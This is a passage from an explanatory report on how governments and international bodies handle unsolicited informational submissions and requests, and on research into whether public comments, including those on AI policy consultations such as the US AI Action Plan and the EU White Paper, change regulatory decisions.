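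A mistakenly high score could also do harm. Companies might adopt the winning framework because the OECD had recommended it, and better frameworks might then struggle to attract users. The Technology Policy Institute raised a similar worry about NIST choosing one design for agent identity.

However, some companies already treat an OECD listing as approval, as Holistic AI did in its announcement. The OECD could reduce this problem without scoring anything by marking each entry to show whether staff had checked only the description, whether anyone independent had tested the tool, and where to read the results. The research group's entry could then link to its measurements and to any attempt by another laboratory to repeat them.

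For now, outsiders do some of the checking. Kaye and Dixon examined the methods behind governance tools, and CeSIA compared the Hiroshima questions with EU law. Both published results that a submitter or an official could use, but neither covered every framework in the catalogue or had to update its work when the OECD added another.

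## What happens to a submission that informs but asks for nothing?

If a submission asks for nothing, a public body can usually file it without replying. The European Commission is an exception because its staff must answer most letters, though a polite thank-you would probably be enough. Adding a request can give the sender stronger rights, especially in the United States, where federal agencies must answer petitions for new rules.

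Suppose the research group that wants developers to repeat their safety tests collects 40 incidents in which an AI model did something harmful that earlier tests had not predicted. The group describes them in a ten-page report of about 4,500 words that makes no recommendations. It sends the report to several public bodies when none of them has invited comments.

### Letters to governments and the European Commission

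In the UK, civil servants would treat the report as public correspondence, which officials answer instead of ministers. Under the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Handling Correspondence* (2021), a department should reply within 20 working days to letters on subjects within its remit. The reply should be "substantive", meaning it answers all or most of the letter's points or questions.

The guide lets a department leave a letter unanswered if it "is for information only" and the head of the department's correspondence unit agrees. The Cabinet Office's *Government Correspondence Hub*, which explains the system to the public, includes the same exception. The exception makes some sense, since an official has little to answer in a report on 40 incidents that asks no question. Departments also don't have to answer letters that promote a product, so a letter from a company presenting its own risk framework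 could fall under both exceptions.

Officials may still read a letter they don't answer. The Cabinet Office says on its contact page that it reads and carefully considers all emails and aims to reply within 20 working days "when a response is required". Outsiders cannot easily check this, and the statement covers only one department.

If the group writes to the wrong department, the 2021 guide says staff should normally transfer the letter themselves, and the other department has five working days to respond to the transfer request. The group could also ask an MP to forward the report, because a minister normally signs the reply to an MP. But ministers can approve the same exception for MPs' letters that only inform, so the MP would do better to add a question.

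European Commission staff are less free to stay silent. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3083 of 4 December 2024* (2024) contains the current Code of Good Administrative Behaviour, which binds Commission staff, including those at the AI Office. They must reply within 15 working days of a letter reaching the responsible department. If they need longer, they must send a holding reply that gives a date for the full one. The group could write in any official EU language and get a reply in the same language.

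The code defines "correspondence" as letters and emails sent to the Commission, so the group's report would count. Staff do not have to answer a letter if they can reasonably regard it as improper, for example because it is repetitive, abusive or pointless. The code makes no exception for letters that only inform. A first report on 40 incidents would hardly be pointless, but staff might find the tenth monthly update repetitive.

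Still, an official could argue that the group has no right to a reply. The relevant part of the code begins with a promise to answer "enquiries", and a report that asks no question may not count as one. The code also aims to avoid administrative burdens that are out of proportion to the benefit. Its broad definition of correspondence seems to favour the group, but the group would have to complain to find out whether it is entitled to a reply.

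The European Commission's *Code of Good Administrative Behaviour and complaints* gives the responsible department two months to answer a complaint. The group would then have one month to request a review, and the Secretary-General would have another month to reply. A complaint about a missing acknowledgement could therefore take four months to settle. The group could also go to the European Ombudsman.

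A reply would not show that anyone had studied the report, because the code does not require staff to assess what they receive. But the reply must name the service responsible and explain how to contact it. That could be more useful to the group than the thanks, since the group would know where to send its next report.

In the US, the Administrative Procedure Act mainly helps people who want an agency to act. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, notes that agencies must promptly notify people whose requests for action they deny. The research group has not requested an action, so the agency has nothing to deny.

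There may still be a record of the report. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep records of their business, and the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request copies. The group could request emails that mention its report and might learn, for example, that an engineer forwarded it to colleagues, although agencies can withhold some internal discussions. Other people can make the same requests, so the group should leave confidential details out of an emailed report as well.

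### A label that keeps a paper off the agenda

Some international organisations use "for information" as a formal category. One is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, which Global Partners Digital lists among the four parts of the UN system that support the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The ITU's Development Sector helps countries expand their use of communications technology. Under the rules that governments revised in Baku in 2025, contributors to the sector's study groups choose between two labels.

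Unlike a paper "for action", a paper "for information" does not go on the meeting's agenda, and participants do not discuss it. It gets a number in a separate series, and the secretariat publishes it only in the language or languages its author supplied. The secretariat may translate an extremely important information paper after the meeting, but only if more than half of the participants ask and the budget allows it. It must translate a paper for action that arrives at least 45 days before the meeting.

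The author states on the cover page whether a paper is for information and what action, if any, it requires. The chair of the meeting can also decide, after consulting the author, that a paper is for information, so the group could not guarantee a discussion just by adding a recommendation to its report.

Delegates can still learn about an information paper from a list of summaries, which the secretariat provides in all the ITU's official languages. A delegate who reads only Arabic could find out that the group's report covers 40 incidents, but could not read the English text. A clear summary might therefore matter more than the report's other nine pages. Authors should write these summaries themselves, and the secretariat tries to write any that are missing.

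The ITU also collects "lessons learned" and suggested best practices from papers with either label and publishes them on the web page for the relevant study topic. The form has a box for these, where the group could write, for instance, that many of the developers had changed their models after the last safety test. The ITU would have to publish that sentence even if nobody had discussed the report at the meeting. Written rules that give an informational submission a use beyond being kept on file are rare.

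An information document can still be important. At the sector's 2025 conference, the ITU listed at least 14, including guidelines for taking part remotely and reports by study group chairs on their groups' activities. Delegates needed this information but did not have to make a decision on it.

Circulating a document does not always make it public. The ITU (2026) posted its own rules of procedure as a study group paper but restricted that copy to people with a particular type of ITU account.

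The research group would also need a way to submit its work. Contributions come from governments, from organisations that belong to the sector, such as companies and universities, and from a few other authorised bodies. A chair can invite individual experts to present a report for information at a meeting, but they cannot take part in its decisions. The sector that writes the ITU's technical standards has its own rules, so the group could not assume the same labels applied there.

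At the ITU, a UN agency or another relevant organisation can send a study group a "liaison statement", which may ask for information or action. If the statement requires action, the study group must prepare a reply, which its chair must approve. The same rules do not require a reply to an information paper.

### Written statements at the UN

The Economic and Social Council, one of the UN's main bodies, accepts written statements from non-governmental organisations it has accredited, as do its commissions, including one on science and technology for development. The Council's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (resolution 1996/31, 1996) sets out who can submit statements and how long they can be.

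| Status | Typical organisation | Word limit for the Council | Word limit for its commissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Works on most of the Council's subjects and has members in many countries | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Special | Has expertise in a few of those subjects | 500 | 1,500 |
| Roster | Can make occasional useful contributions | 500, by invitation only | 1,500, by invitation only |

Governments decide which organisations get each status. Applicants need a headquarters, a democratically adopted constitution and a way for members to hold them accountable. Most of their money should come from members or national affiliates, and an organisation with other funding has to explain why. A company or an individual researcher could not file a statement this way, and a small research group might not qualify either.

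Even with special status, the group could not have its whole report circulated automatically. The report is 4,500 words long, and the limit is 1,500 words for a commission and 500 for the Council. The group would have to provide a summary, which the UN would circulate unless the Council or commission specifically requested the full text.

A commission can recommend that an organisation with special expertise carry out a study or write a paper for it, and the word limits then do not apply. This route is better for long technical work, but the group cannot start it alone. An official or delegate who already knew about the 40 incidents might suggest it.

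The Secretary-General circulates the statement by sending it to the members of the Council or commission. Before that, the Secretary-General can comment on the text, and the submitting organisation must give the comments "due consideration". The UN does not have to circulate an obsolete statement, such as one about a matter the body has already settled.

These rules do not disadvantage a statement that contains no request. One of the resolution's two reasons for consulting organisations is to obtain "expert information or advice", and the other is to hear the views of organisations that represent important parts of public opinion. But the provisions on written statements do not require members to discuss a statement or reply to it, and a government delegate could leave the group's summary unread without breaking any rule.

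### What "takes note" means

UN bodies often state in a resolution that they "take note" of a document. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001) describes both as "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The phrase is therefore not evidence of success, as senders sometimes want to present it, or of polite rejection, as critics may see it.

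The UN General Assembly adopted *Meaning of terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001) as decision 55/488 on 7 September 2001, according to the document's record. The decision repeated a point already in an annex to the Assembly's rules of procedure.

The phrase "takes note" would probably affect the research group only indirectly, because the General Assembly mostly takes note of reports from UN officials and bodies, not of papers from outsiders. If the UN's Scientific Panel on AI cited the 40 incidents in its annual report and the Assembly took note of that report, the phrase would not show whether governments accepted the group's findings. Neither the group nor a developer whose model had caused one of the incidents could use it as evidence that governments had accepted or doubted them.

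Governments customarily express approval with a warmer verb, such as "welcomes" or "endorses". Even those verbs would normally apply to the Panel's report as a whole, not to each source it cites.

### Finding a way into an OECD committee

The OECD does not appear to have a public rule that lets an outsider submit a paper to one of its committees. Its committees, like others, can receive papers either for information or for decision. But the OECD seems to have published no equivalent of the ITU's rules, from which the research group could learn which label its report would get or what would happen as a result.

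In practice, the group would probably need a government delegate, or an advisory body with a seat, to raise its report. Business at OECD's *2023 Policy Group Profiles* (2023) promotes access to committees, working parties and expert groups as a benefit of membership.

The group could also send its report directly to the secretariat staff who work on AI incidents. This route might suit an informational report better than it would suit a demand, because staff could use 40 well-documented cases in their own analysis. Their decision would depend on their current project and their opinion of the evidence. If they chose not to use the cases, no committee minutes would record the reason.

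### What changes when the group makes a request

The group could keep its ten pages as they are and add a request on the last one. The effect would vary widely between bodies:

| Recipient | Report without a request | Report with a request |
|---|---|---|
| UK department | May decide not to reply | Should normally answer the request within 20 working days |
| European Commission | Should reply within 15 working days | Same deadline, but the group can complain if the reply ignores its question |
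| ITU development study group | Publishes it separately and does not discuss it | Can put it on the agenda if it is relevant and on time |
| UN Economic and Social Council | Circulates it, if the sender has the right status | No difference under the rules on written statements |
| US agency that can make rules | Has no requested action to grant or deny | Must respond if the request is a petition for a rule |

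The difference between asking and only informing is greatest in the US. Section 553(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act gives any "interested person" the right to petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. According to ACUS's *Petitions for Rulemaking*, the agency must respond within a reasonable time and, if it denies the petition, must promptly notify the petitioner and briefly state its grounds.

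The group might petition for a rule that requires developers to report serious incidents within 30 days, using its 40 cases as evidence. The agency would then have to decide whether to propose the rule. If the group had sent only the cases, the agency could have filed them without deciding anything.

The group would need to choose an agency with the legal power to make such a rule. The US centre for testing AI would be a poor choice because it writes voluntary guidance. If the incidents involved driverless cars, the federal road safety agency might be better. The group would also need to check the agency's procedure, because agencies have wide discretion over how they receive and consider petitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking*. The service calls the petition a potentially efficient and "arguably underused" way to seek a particular action.

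An agency can refuse a petition and give only a short reason. The company Exhaustless petitioned the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose regulations allowed it to dismiss petitions that did not raise an immediate safety concern or that it could not take up because of other priorities. The FAA decided that the petition did not raise such a concern and told Exhaustless it would keep the petition in a database and might consider it in future.

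The FAA had put the petition on file, much as it might have done with a letter that made no request. But Exhaustless also received a formal decision with a reason, which it could challenge in court. This advantage was small. The federal appeals court in Washington described its review of such refusals as "extremely limited" and "highly deferential" in its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces.

Petitioners can also wait a long time. PEER's *EPA Is Graveyard for Rulemaking Petitions* reports that one branch of the Environmental Protection Agency had fully addressed less than 5% of the petitions it received over 30 years. PEER is a campaign group that supports public employees, and other agencies may do much better than this one branch. Still, the figure is a warning that a legal duty to respond "within a reasonable time" does not guarantee a quick answer.

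In the EU, the group could petition the European Parliament. Article 227 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives this right to EU citizens and to people and organisations based in the EU. The petition must concern a matter that falls within the EU's fields of activity and directly affects the petitioner. Someone harmed by one of the models would have a stronger case than a group that had only studied the incidents, which might not count as directly affected.

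The European Parliament's petitions committee decides whether a petition is admissible and explains any rejection to the petitioner. It can ask the Commission to look into an admissible petition. A report that only describes the same incidents, sent to a member of the Parliament, would not start this procedure. Parliament cannot make a new AI law alone, so even a successful petition would be an early step toward one.

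Some readers may trust the data less if it comes with a request. The group could avoid this by publishing the report without recommendations and sending a separate, short petition that cites it. The agency would then have a petition to answer, and researchers could use the report without appearing to support the petition.

### What silence means

If the group has heard nothing from a UK department after two months, officials may have read the report and used the exception for letters that only inform, they may be late, or somebody may have lost it. The group could not tell which, and would be wrong to treat the silence as agreement or rejection.

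Delay used to be a likely explanation for not getting a reply from the Cabinet Office. It answered only 48% of the public correspondence it received in 2019 within 20 working days. The figure rose to 82% for 2020 and 88% for the first ten months of 2021, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament. These figures are old, cover one department, and do not show how many of the remaining letters eventually got a reply.

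More recent figures would not help the group much, because the Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025* covers letters from members of Parliament, not from the public. Neither the UK nor the other bodies seem to have published figures on how many informational submissions officials read, passed on or used.

Silence from the ITU or the Economic and Social Council would be normal, and the group should check the list of documents to see whether its paper was circulated. Silence from the European Commission would be more surprising. If 15 working days pass without even a holding reply, the group could reasonably suspect that staff missed the deadline or thought the report did not need an answer, and could write again, citing the code.

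A body's response may reveal little about a report's quality. An acknowledgement shows that the report arrived, circulation shows that members could have read it, and publication lets other people find it. A later citation is better evidence of use, because somebody had to find the report and connect it with their own work, though a body might cite the report only to disagree with it.

Bodies such as the UN's Scientific Panel also draw on published work, so someone may cite the report without having seen the submitted copy. The group could later search for citations if it put the report online with a clear title and date. If it only emailed the report, an official could use the idea without naming the source, and the group would have no easy way to know.

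The group can also make a reply more likely, without proposing a policy, by ending its covering letter with a factual question, such as which team handles evidence on AI incidents. A UK department would then find it harder to treat the letter as "for information only", and the Commission would have an enquiry to answer. Neither would have to assess the 40 incidents, but the group would learn whom to contact about them.

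## Do submissions change what institutions decide?

Comments on proposed US rules sometimes change the final version, more often when commenters ask for clearer wording than when they ask for a different policy. Some studies have found that businesses influence rules more than other commenters do. Researchers know less about AI policy, where they have mostly compared the subjects in the comments with those in the final document.

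If an agency's final rule requires the repeat tests that the research group wants, the group may have persuaded the agency. But staff may have planned the tests already, a developer may have suggested them in a private meeting, or the group may have picked up the idea from an official's speech.

### Why a match proves little

A change that matches a comment can easily be a coincidence, because agencies make many changes between the draft and final versions of a rule. Leahey reported on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog *Notice & Comment* that only one-third of the obligations agencies propose survive to the final rule. Using a different measure, Fan and Yao (2026) found in *Who Gets Heeded?* that the EPA left just under half of the obligations in its environmental rules unchanged. A commenter who objected to ten obligations could therefore expect the EPA to change about five of them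 even if nobody read the comment, though not always in the direction the commenter wanted.

Private lobbying can also produce a match between a submission and the final decision. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important US rules before agencies publish them. The political scientists Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much rules changed during this review, then compared the changes with records of the office's meetings with outside groups. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that supports stronger regulation, they found that more lobbying led to more substantive changes and that the process tended to favour businesses. Someone who had read only the public comments could easily have credited those comments with the changes.

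Researchers have four main ways to look for influence:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing drafts with final texts | What changed, and at which stage | Who or what caused the change |
| Matching text with software | Shared or altered wording in thousands of documents | Small edits with large effects, and ideas the agency rewrote |
| Coding requests against outcomes | How often different groups got what they asked for | Changes the agency would have made anyway |
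| Interviews and surveys | What officials say persuaded them | What officials have forgotten or would rather not admit |

Text matching is fast, but it can be badly wrong about what a change means. Changing an incident-reporting deadline from "30 days" to "300 days", for example, adds one character but gives a company ten times as long to report. Fan and Yao used software to compare the wording of proposed and final obligations. Among the obligations that drew the most comments, it classified 58 as edited without a change of substance. The two researchers then reviewed the obligations without seeing the software's answers, asking whether a regulated company would have to behave differently. After their corrections, the category held only 15.

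Surveys can provide information that the documents leave out. According to Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. However, former officials may prefer to remember the influence of good data rather than political pressure.

### Studies of US rules

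Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence on US regulations. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analyzed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence, while attention from the president did not.

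Success also depends on what commenters request. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Agencies answered comments about a rule's legal basis in much more detail than other comments, possibly because they expected lawsuits, but they rarely changed policy as a result.

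In Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text, as Tran and colleagues report. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

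An agency can cite a comment without acting on it, which is a problem for studies that treat citations as a sign of influence. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, responded more to high-quality comments from members of Congress than to comments from powerful members. This is encouraging for people with good arguments and no power, but Kinnard measured responses by citations in the final rules, so the comments may not have changed what the commission decided.

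Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examined a random sample of 182 hand-coded rulemakings. Tribal governments and community groups from places exposed to pollution were among the organisations least likely to get the policy changes they asked for. Changes were more likely when public interest law organisations raised environmental justice concerns. Dwidar's research, discussed in a Niskanen Center interview, found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. Lawyers and allies may make a comment more persuasive, but they may also prefer to join causes that already have a good chance of success.

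### An audit of 12,243 obligations

Fan and Yao studied individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, because a commenter usually wants to change one part of a long rule. They used a language model to help extract 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 EPA rulemakings between 2010 and 2022, then matched the obligations to a sample of about 70,000 comments.

The EPA revised 69.0% of the 168 obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Comments may have caused some of that difference, but some rules both attract more comments and change more overall. Among obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). Comments could therefore have nearly tripled the odds, slightly reduced them or made no difference.

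Commenters' support or opposition also didn't seem to affect whether the EPA revised an obligation. The agency revised 62.3% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of the revised obligations had drawn no matching comments. The researchers suggest that agencies change drafts mainly for other reasons, such as White House review, their own technical reassessment or the threat of litigation. This is plausible, but the study could have missed relevant comments. More than half of the comments sent to the EPA in those years consisted only of attachments, and the researchers recovered the text of just 1,634 of them. Organisations often send their arguments as attachments, so the missing files may include some of the comments most likely to change a rule.

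### The EU's White Paper on AI

The European Commission consulted on its White Paper on AI in the first half of 2020, before it proposed the AI Act. It received more than 1,250 contributions from all over the world, according to Wahl's *Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* (2020). In the online questionnaire, 90% of participants feared that AI could violate fundamental rights, and 60.7% wanted the EU to revise its product liability law to cover the risks of certain AI applications. Participants disagreed about whether new rules should be limited to high-risk applications, with 42.5% in favour and 30.6% sceptical.

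Respondents who wanted the rules limited to high-risk applications and those who wanted broader rules could both claim some success. The AI Act has detailed requirements for high-risk systems, but it also bans some uses and regulates general-purpose models. It is harder to show that either group's answers caused this outcome. The Commission had already thought of limiting the rules to high-risk applications, since it asked respondents about the idea, and the European Parliament and member governments later negotiated changes to its proposal.

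Questionnaire percentages are a poor starting point for tracing influence, since thousands of people could hold the same general view. The Commission made the contributions available, and an unusual suggestion from one of them would be easier to trace through the impact assessment, the proposal and the final law.

### The US AI Action Plan

Researchers have made more detailed comparisons for the AI Action Plan, the White House's 2025 statement of AI priorities. Officials asked for comments from 6 February to 15 March, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses. The plan came out on 23 July.

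Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan, writing for IAPP, compared the plan with the 755 comments that came from organisations. They found that it had taken up some of the most common themes and left out others:

| Common theme in organisations' comments | Is it in the plan? |
|---|---|
| AI education and retraining for workers | Yes |
| Data centres and energy supply | Yes; the plan went further than commenters and proposed cutting environmental rules |
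| Support for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Partly; NIST has a large role, but the plan wants it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
| Guidance on copyright | No |
| A national privacy law | No |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses | No |

The plan also gave priority to fighting "woke AI", which only a few organisations had treated as important.

The matches may owe little to the comments. President Trump had ordered the plan in January, and companies could read the order's stated aim before they wrote: to sustain American dominance in AI for the sake of competitiveness and national security. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, found that industry's comments stressed American leadership, national security and innovation. Some companies doubtless believed this anyway, but others may have chosen arguments they knew the White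 House would like, which would mean that most of the influence ran from the government to the companies.

The plan's omissions are ambiguous too. It did not cover legislative priorities, which may explain why it omits a privacy law. It also omits copyright, but Trump discussed the subject in the speech announcing the plan. He said that enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation, which was the opposite of what most commenters wanted.

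*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to find the main topics in the comments and the plan. It concluded that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and individuals' concerns less. This fits IAPP's findings. But a shared topic doesn't show whose side the government took, since an artist who wants payment for training data and a developer who wants to use it for free are both writing about copyright.

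### Who comments, and who is missing

The mix of commenters varies greatly between consultations. Individuals sent about 93% of the responses on the Action Plan, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank IFP. They made up 83% of respondents to Canada's 2025 consultation, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three smaller consultations: Australia's on responsible AI, the US's on AI models that anyone can download, and Colombia's on a draft roadmap.

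| Respondents | Australia (447 published) | US (326) | Colombia (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies and trade associations | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Universities and research organisations | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Charities and civil society groups | 14% | 5% | 4% |
| Government | 1% | 0% | 11% |

The Colombian figures are not quite comparable. The ministry's form asked people which sector they worked in, so a professor who wrote in a private capacity may have counted as a university.

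Where submissions come from also varies between consultations. Most submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, while Germany and Belgium had the most respondents to the EU's consultation on the definition of AI.

Aaronson and Moreno argue that all three governments mostly heard from people who already followed AI policy. None made much effort to advertise its consultation to anyone else. Colombia gave people just over a week to comment and published its final roadmap six days after the deadline, without identifying any changes based on the comments. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones. That is possible with only 73 responses, but the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content.

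Australia did better. It allowed two months for comments, held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants, and replied publicly to some submissions. It also explained how comments had influenced its decision to set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still decline to call any of the three governments "responsive", which seems too harsh a judgement of Australia.

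Most US rules draw very few comments. A speaker at ACUS's *Forum on Enhancing Public Input in Agency Rulemaking* put the median number of comments on a rule at about 12 and the most common number at zero. One careful comment on an obscure technical rule may be the only outside view officials see.

Tran and colleagues wanted to test the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. They collected comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information related to AI, and used language models to extract the sources that 2,664 of the comments cited.

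They found little sign of this. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. About 42% of the research cited had not yet been peer reviewed, with no clear difference between types of commenter.

Companies may cite less because they have other ways to persuade officials, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. The study could not test whether any of the evidence changed a decision, because many of the requests have not led to a regulation.

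The researchers also suggest that civil society groups, since they cite many kinds of source, act as "honest brokers" who give officials a wider range of options. This is a generous reading, because a campaign group can cite laws, news stories and research that all support the same policy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies each comment favoured.

This kind of analysis includes very few individuals. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, and individuals had written at least 8,327 of them. That filter makes sense in a study of citations, but an official who used it would miss most of the people who wrote in.

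### Mass and machine-written comments

US agencies sometimes receive more comments than their staff can read one by one. The Federal Communications Commission received over 20 million in 2017 on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The EPA received over 4 million on its 2014 plan to cut power plant emissions. The Center for Progressive Reform says that in some high-profile cases, comments came from bots or carried the names of people who had not sent them or did not exist.

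Many mass comments come from real people who use a template. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical comments, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from a small-business owner with clients in entertainment. Both objected that AI companies had used their work without consent or payment. The shared wording shows that somebody organised a campaign, but both senders may have sincerely held the views they submitted.

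Earlier research found that mass comments have little measurable effect on final rules. This is reasonable for technical questions, because repeating an argument adds nothing to it. But Balla and Bunea (2026) point out in *No Further Comment* that officials also make value judgements that affect people's lives and livelihoods. A campaign can show officials that many people care. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies compromise by counting form letters as a sign of public concern but not as independent technical evidence.

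The number of responses is a poor guide to public opinion. According to IFP, about 95% of individuals' comments on the Action Plan, or roughly 8,800, concerned copyright, and many focused on artists. Yet when the White House (2025) published the responses, it said that their number "reflects the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI", and Carvão and colleagues called them a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI".

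Americans as a whole are probably less preoccupied with copyright than the people who sent comments. An illustrator who fears losing work to AI has a much stronger reason to write to the government than someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinner. A survey of a few thousand randomly chosen Americans could estimate how many share the illustrator's concern. The comments show only that thousands of people felt strongly enough to write, which is still useful to know.

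Language models make campaigns harder to spot. Tran and colleagues treated comments as near-duplicates if their software scored them as more than 90% similar. This would catch a form letter with only the job title changed, but probably not 500 versions reworded by a language model. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that agencies flag AI-generated near-duplicates from a single sender, which would require agencies to recognise them.

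The same models could help people who have never read a regulation write useful comments. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) warns that they could also widen the gap between these people and organisations that already comment often, because those organisations may make better use of them. Whether a person or a model wrote a technical argument shouldn't matter much, since officials can check the reasoning either way, but an account of losing a job to AI is worthless as evidence if the job loss never happened.

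### Legitimacy without power?

Critics say consultation makes decisions look democratic while leaving all the power with officials. The law professor Mendelson (2012) described "bold claims" that accepting comments makes an agency's decision "essentially self-legitimating". Fan and Yao warn that an equal right to comment is of little use to people who lack the time and expertise to find the obligation that affects them and argue against it. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake* adds that the US procedure gives businesses an outsized role while draining agencies' resources.

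Studies partly support the view that submissions have little effect on decisions. Yackee and Yackee found that only businesses influenced the rules they examined, and Love found that agencies usually cited comments without changing the binding text. The most common concern in the responses on the Action Plan does not appear in the plan. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across its member countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

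However, a consultation doesn't bind a government, which can have good reasons to reject a popular request. The criticism is more convincing when the government gives no reasons. The White House could have told more than 8,000 people in one paragraph why it left copyright out of the plan.

Defenders of consultation reply that it catches mistakes. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) argues that agencies make more reasoned decisions when they must grapple with the views of the people concerned. Balla and Bunea say that comments containing legal, economic, scientific or technical information sometimes significantly shape what governments do.

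Shapiro's results offer some support, since agencies often clarified wording that commenters found unclear. In the Supreme Court's air pollution case, however, the EPA failed to address a weakness that commenters had spotted. None of these studies counts how many mistakes comments have caught, so the size of this benefit is unclear.

Defenders also value the public record, and the evidence for this benefit is better. IFP, IAPP and Karakanta and colleagues could study the Action Plan because the White House had published the responses. Outsiders cannot do the same for the EU's Code of Practice because its survey responses are confidential.

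But the record also has drawbacks. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research which found that organised interests tend to submit massive comments that seem designed for later lawsuits. A company with a large legal team can benefit from this more easily than a small research group can.

Cutting back consultation can put individuals at a disadvantage to well-connected organisations. Balla and Bunea report that the European Commission sped up several proposals in 2025 by shortening or skipping its usual consultations. It held targeted online meetings instead, and most attendees represented interest organisations. In April of that year, President Trump told US agencies to repeal certain regulations without inviting comments. In both cases, individuals lost a formal way to object, while well-connected organisations could still talk to officials directly.
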